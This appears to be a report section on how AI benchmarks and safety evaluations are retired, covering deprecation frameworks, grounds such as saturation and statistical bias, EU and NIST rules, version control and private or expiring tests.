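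The evidence on customer demand for benchmark scores is indirect. Dan and colleagues write that companies use Pro scores to choose between models, which gives developers a reason to publish them. But nobody has shown that a developer lost customers by leaving out an old score, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified without waiting for its competitors. Continued use may therefore be due as much to how easy it is to run one more test as to lock-in.

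OpenAI's framework defines its thresholds by what a model can do and leaves the choice of test open, so the company could drop both coding tests without changing its rules. It announced both decisions and gave its reasons. AISI's networks and Anthropic's biology tests are weaker evidence about lock-in. AISI and Anthropic changed or kept them mostly because models had become more capable, not because a critic had shown the tests to be invalid.

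## Who can retire a safety evaluation

To retire a test properly, someone needs the authority to withdraw it, a stated reason, a place to post the notice where users will see it, and a replacement. Past attempts have often lacked one of these. Brugger had good reasons for retiring the KDD Cup data but no control over the UCI pages where people downloaded it. Microsoft could take down MS-Celeb-1M but gave users no reason to delete their copies. OpenAI explained why it was dropping SWE-bench Verified and suggested a replacement, but it controlled only its own reports.

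### What benchmark makers do after publication

A benchmark's makers are the obvious people to retire it, because they know how they built it and control the original page. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of AI safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. Only one regularly updated a published benchmark, while the other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

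The developers knew that tests go out of date. The one who made updates thought a test question stopped being valid once someone shared it, because it would then end up in training data, and so estimated an "expiration date" for each published dataset. The others mostly lacked the time, money or incentive to make updates. One had meant to keep improving a benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, would have needed new data that was hard to get.

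The interviewees in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations either. They relied on internal tests, which they kept revising based on user logs, feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Makers of public tests therefore hear little from the people who evaluate real products. Li and colleagues think this leaves those makers with neither a reason to maintain their tests nor the information they would need to do it.

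Five interviews can show that a reason exists, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, one updater out of five would be consistent with a true share from under 1% to about 72%. This sample wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and social media. The interviewees' specialities included bias, toxicity and well-being, but not hacking or weapons, where makers may behave differently. Companies also still publish scores on public tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. Both findings could be true if companies use public tests to compare and advertise their models and internal tests to make decisions.

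### A procedure for withdrawing datasets

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, examined six datasets that their makers had wholly or partly withdrawn. Three had vanished from their websites without explanation. Only the makers of Tiny Images had told people to stop using the data and delete their copies. To replace such improvised withdrawals, Luccioni and colleagues propose that the makers publish a report with six parts:

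1. The reasons for the withdrawal, including who might be harmed by further use.
2. A plan for restricting access, announcing the change and dealing with derivative datasets.
3. A way for users to appeal, with a named contact.
4. A timeline.
5. Rules for later access, for example by historians or auditors.
6. A publication check, in which conferences make authors confirm that they haven't used withdrawn data.

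The report would then replace the dataset at a permanent address. Journal articles already have such addresses, called DOIs, but only about 3% of computer vision datasets had them. Finally, a major conference or professional society would keep a central list of withdrawn datasets, where people could also report faults in other people's data.

Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical dataset of faces. The laboratory that made it e-mails everyone who downloaded it, asks another website to remove its copy, and gives users 30 days to appeal. The procedure works here because the laboratory kept the users' e-mail addresses. The maker of a dataset that anyone can download anonymously would have to rely on the permanent address and the central list.

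*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends the framework to people who share data. But individual researchers can't set up a central list or a publication check by themselves. The procedure also depends on makers being willing to withdraw their data, since outsiders can only report a fault.

### Seven grounds for retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues adapted this framework to benchmarks in 2025. Their version lets governments, industry panels and other outside bodies retire all or part of a test. It lists seven possible grounds for doing so, which the right-hand column below illustrates using the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

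| Ground | Meaning | Original multiple-choice TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The top scores leave little room for improvement | Not met when the critique appeared, as the record was 80.8% |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Plausible for a public test, but an assessor would need evidence |
| Statistical bias | Imbalances in the data let models score well without the intended ability | Met, because the right answer often stands out from the wrong ones |
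| Annotation errors | Too many labels are wrong | Not the subject of the critique |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters | Not met |
| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer holds | Met, because testers began showing models all the options at once |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | An assessor would have to check for outdated answers |

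San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and compare the criteria to case law, which develops through precedent, so a lot depends on the assessor's judgement. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined, so a body that retired every test with a known problem would retire two thirds of them.

In the assessment phase, one of three in the process, the assessor decides whether to retire all or part of the test. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that makers can often repair statistical bias, while an invalidated assumption usually calls for full retirement. For TruthfulQA, it would be sensible to withdraw the format that shows all the options but keep the questions, which testers can still use with written answers.

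The second phase is a report that names the affected version, gives the reasons and a date, recommends a replacement and explains how to read old results. For TruthfulQA, it could say that old rankings are probably still useful, but that a high score from a model that was shown all the options is not good evidence of truthfulness. It should recommend the cleaned subset of 476 pairs from the version with one right and one wrong answer per question. The full version also has a shortcut, so if the report recommends that instead, it should at least include a warning.

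The last phase is to notify people that the test has been retired. The notice should appear where the makers first published the test, catalogues should mark it as retired, and the assessor should contact users whose results may be invalid. For TruthfulQA, reaching the maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness and OpenCompass would be especially important, because people can run the test through those tools without visiting its page.

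TruthfulQA's makers have already done some of this by releasing and recommending a repaired version. San Joaquin and colleagues also consider cases where the makers can't or won't act. In one, a university group has run out of money to maintain a test of whether models can help people make controlled chemicals. A government safety institute asks the group to retire the test, waits for a reply, and then retires the test itself. In a more urgent case, the institute retires the test first and tells the group afterwards. The group appeals and produces a repaired version, and the institute updates its notice to recommend that version.

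The recommended replacement for a retired evaluation can also fail. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a sample report on the original SWE-bench, using real flaws in the benchmark but fictional dates. In it, they recommended that users switch to SWE-bench Verified by November 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified three months after that deadline. A retirement notice therefore needs a date for reviewing its recommendations.

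### A retirement list in Brussels

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, keep a list of retired tests for dangerous capabilities. The office would review the tests that companies commonly use, drawing on published criticism, expert advice and its own testing of models. It would then tell national authorities which tests it had retired, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their reports by a deadline.

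It isn't clear that the office has the authority to do this. San Joaquin and colleagues read two articles of the AI Act as giving it the tasks of managing evaluations of high-risk models and supplementing the benchmarks used to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Forbidding a benchmark goes beyond supplementing the existing ones, so the office could probably publish an advisory list but might need a clearer mandate to penalise a company for using a listed test.

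A public list would also attract lobbying, because a company could gain if a test its rivals do well on were retired. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose that the office publish its reasons, allow appeals and include independent experts on the review board. These safeguards would slow the retirement of tests, including broken ones.

### Whether official rules would freeze old tests

So far, European rules mostly set a standard for evaluations instead of naming benchmarks that critics might later discredit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in managing serious risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says suitable evaluations include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift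 studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something.

The Code also requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework is no longer adequate. A convincing refutation of an important test could count as such grounds. When signatories update a framework, they must record "how and why" in a changelog and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. But these duties don't make anyone responsible for a shared public test.

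Other provisions concern the quality of the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, such as giving the model tools or more computing time, but a company could follow this rule and still use a flawed set of questions. A template for safety frameworks from METR (2025), partly derived from the Code, covers that problem better because it also calls for scientific standards of validity and reproducibility, which a test with a known shortcut would have trouble meeting.

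Some of the Code's provisions could keep old tests in use. Signatories needn't repeat parts of an earlier risk assessment that are "still appropriate", and the lighter tests they run between full assessments needn't meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, a company can also skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Evidence of similar safety includes comparable performance on benchmarks, so a company that wants the exemption has a reason to prefer tests already run on the earlier model.

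A proposal by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, could create stronger lock-in. It would combine capability measures with safety benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk. Officials would then have to decide which benchmarks counted, and companies would have good reason to keep using those. The centre itself describes the landscape of safety benchmarks as "still in development", which is a reason not to write particular ones into the rules yet.

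An official list of retired tests would do less to keep the field from changing than a list of approved ones, because companies could still choose any test not on it. But people may take a test's absence from the list as an endorsement. The Code leaves room for such a list. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance "in light of new developments".

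American guidance is voluntary too. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Advice on choosing benchmarks could steer evaluators away from discredited ones, but NIST can't make anyone follow it. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, leaves out how to build evaluations and how to interpret their results. An assessor would need to understand both to decide whether to retire a test.

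MLCommons, an industry consortium, numbers the versions of its safety benchmark. It published version 0.5 in 2024 and launched version 1.0, called AILuminate, that December. San Joaquin and colleagues cite AILuminate in support of version control, and recommend that every reported score show the version beside the benchmark's name. Readers can then see which version produced a score, but a new version doesn't retire the old one unless its makers also tell people to switch.

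### Version numbers and warnings

Version numbers take little effort to assign, and without them researchers can unknowingly compare results from different versions of a dataset. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that several versions of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements, had circulated for years with slightly different numbers, so published scores on "Iris" weren't necessarily comparable. They recommend that repositories, the websites that host datasets, assign a new version number whenever a file changes.

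They also want repositories to show a retirement report on the page where people used to download the data. Papers With Code did something similar for Tiny Images, with a banner stating that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". Clear documentation can also prevent ordinary mistakes. In a popular dataset on liver disorders, one column serves only to divide the rows into training and test sets. In many highly cited papers, researchers mistook it for the diagnosis and trained programs to predict it.

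Longjohn and colleagues work at the University of California, Irvine, which hosts the KDD Cup data, and write partly from experience as repository curators. Two years after their paper, the university's pages still had no warning about that data. The researchers admit it isn't clear how to get repositories to adopt such practices. Curators have to judge data from many fields, and some repositories see their job as only storing data.

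A warning also doesn't reach people who use copies hosted elsewhere. Luccioni and colleagues report that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft took it down. A publication check would catch some of these users when they submitted a paper, but it would need exceptions for researchers who have to use a dataset to study its flaws. It also wouldn't affect companies that publish scores in their own reports.

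### Expiry dates and automatic checks

If a test has an expiry date, no one has to argue about whether it has become bad enough to retire. The maker sets the date at the start, when there are no earlier scores to protect, and users know they will have to switch to another test. If most users switch on the same date, they also avoid the coordination problem that keeps a field using an old test.

A retirement date is hard to choose. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. A rule that retired every test after five years would therefore discard many that could still distinguish the best models, while leaving many saturated ones in use. Akhtar and colleagues suggest retiring a test when it meets a condition instead, such as when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable.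 This works for saturation, but it may miss tests that models can pass by a shortcut, because the shortcut may stay hidden until someone looks for it.

Automatic monitoring has the same weakness. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks on three measures, weighted roughly equally: how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how widely developers of strong models report them. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, scored highest, at 0.68, while GSM8K scored 0.22.

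None of the three measures is about validity, and two of them can reward a bad test. A discredited test gains points if developers keep reporting scores on it. Broken items can also make it look as if models still have a lot to learn. The main part of the room-for-improvement measure is

room for improvement = 1 − average score

with stronger models counting for more in the average. If 30% of a test's items are impossible to pass, this can never fall below 0.3. The figure for AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that models now mostly solve, is 0.11. The broken test would look healthier, so an index like this can help find saturated tests but can't replace an audit of the items.

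### Secret and changing tests

Keeping the items private prevents models from training on them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has a programme that does this by evaluating models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process both pictures and text. But Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a difference. Private items can also contain shortcuts and wrong labels, and fewer people can find them.

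Critics object that private and frequently updated tests lose two of the main benefits of a public benchmark. Readers can't compare scores from year to year if the questions have changed, and outsiders can't check questions they can't see.

Evaluators can make scores from the old and new versions of a test much more comparable by running an old model on the new version. Suppose model A scored 70% on the old test and model B scores 60% on the new one. B looks worse, but if A gets only 45% on the new test, B is 15 points ahead on the same questions. Outsiders may be unable to make this comparison once the company withdraws A from sale. Longjohn and colleagues add that when a test keeps changing, models with real ability should generally stay ahead of those that rely on a trick. That helps with ranking models, but a decision about safeguards may depend on the score itself.

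Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish general descriptions of their internal evaluations, which would reveal a badly designed test but not a wrong answer key. An owner could also publish the questions after retiring them so that critics could check what the old scores meant, but by then the company would already have relied on those scores to release models. Independent evaluators can examine private questions while the test is still in use, and the Code generally requires outside evaluation. If an evaluator finds a flaw and can't publish it, the owner can still correct the test, but other companies using the same test won't learn that their results are wrong.
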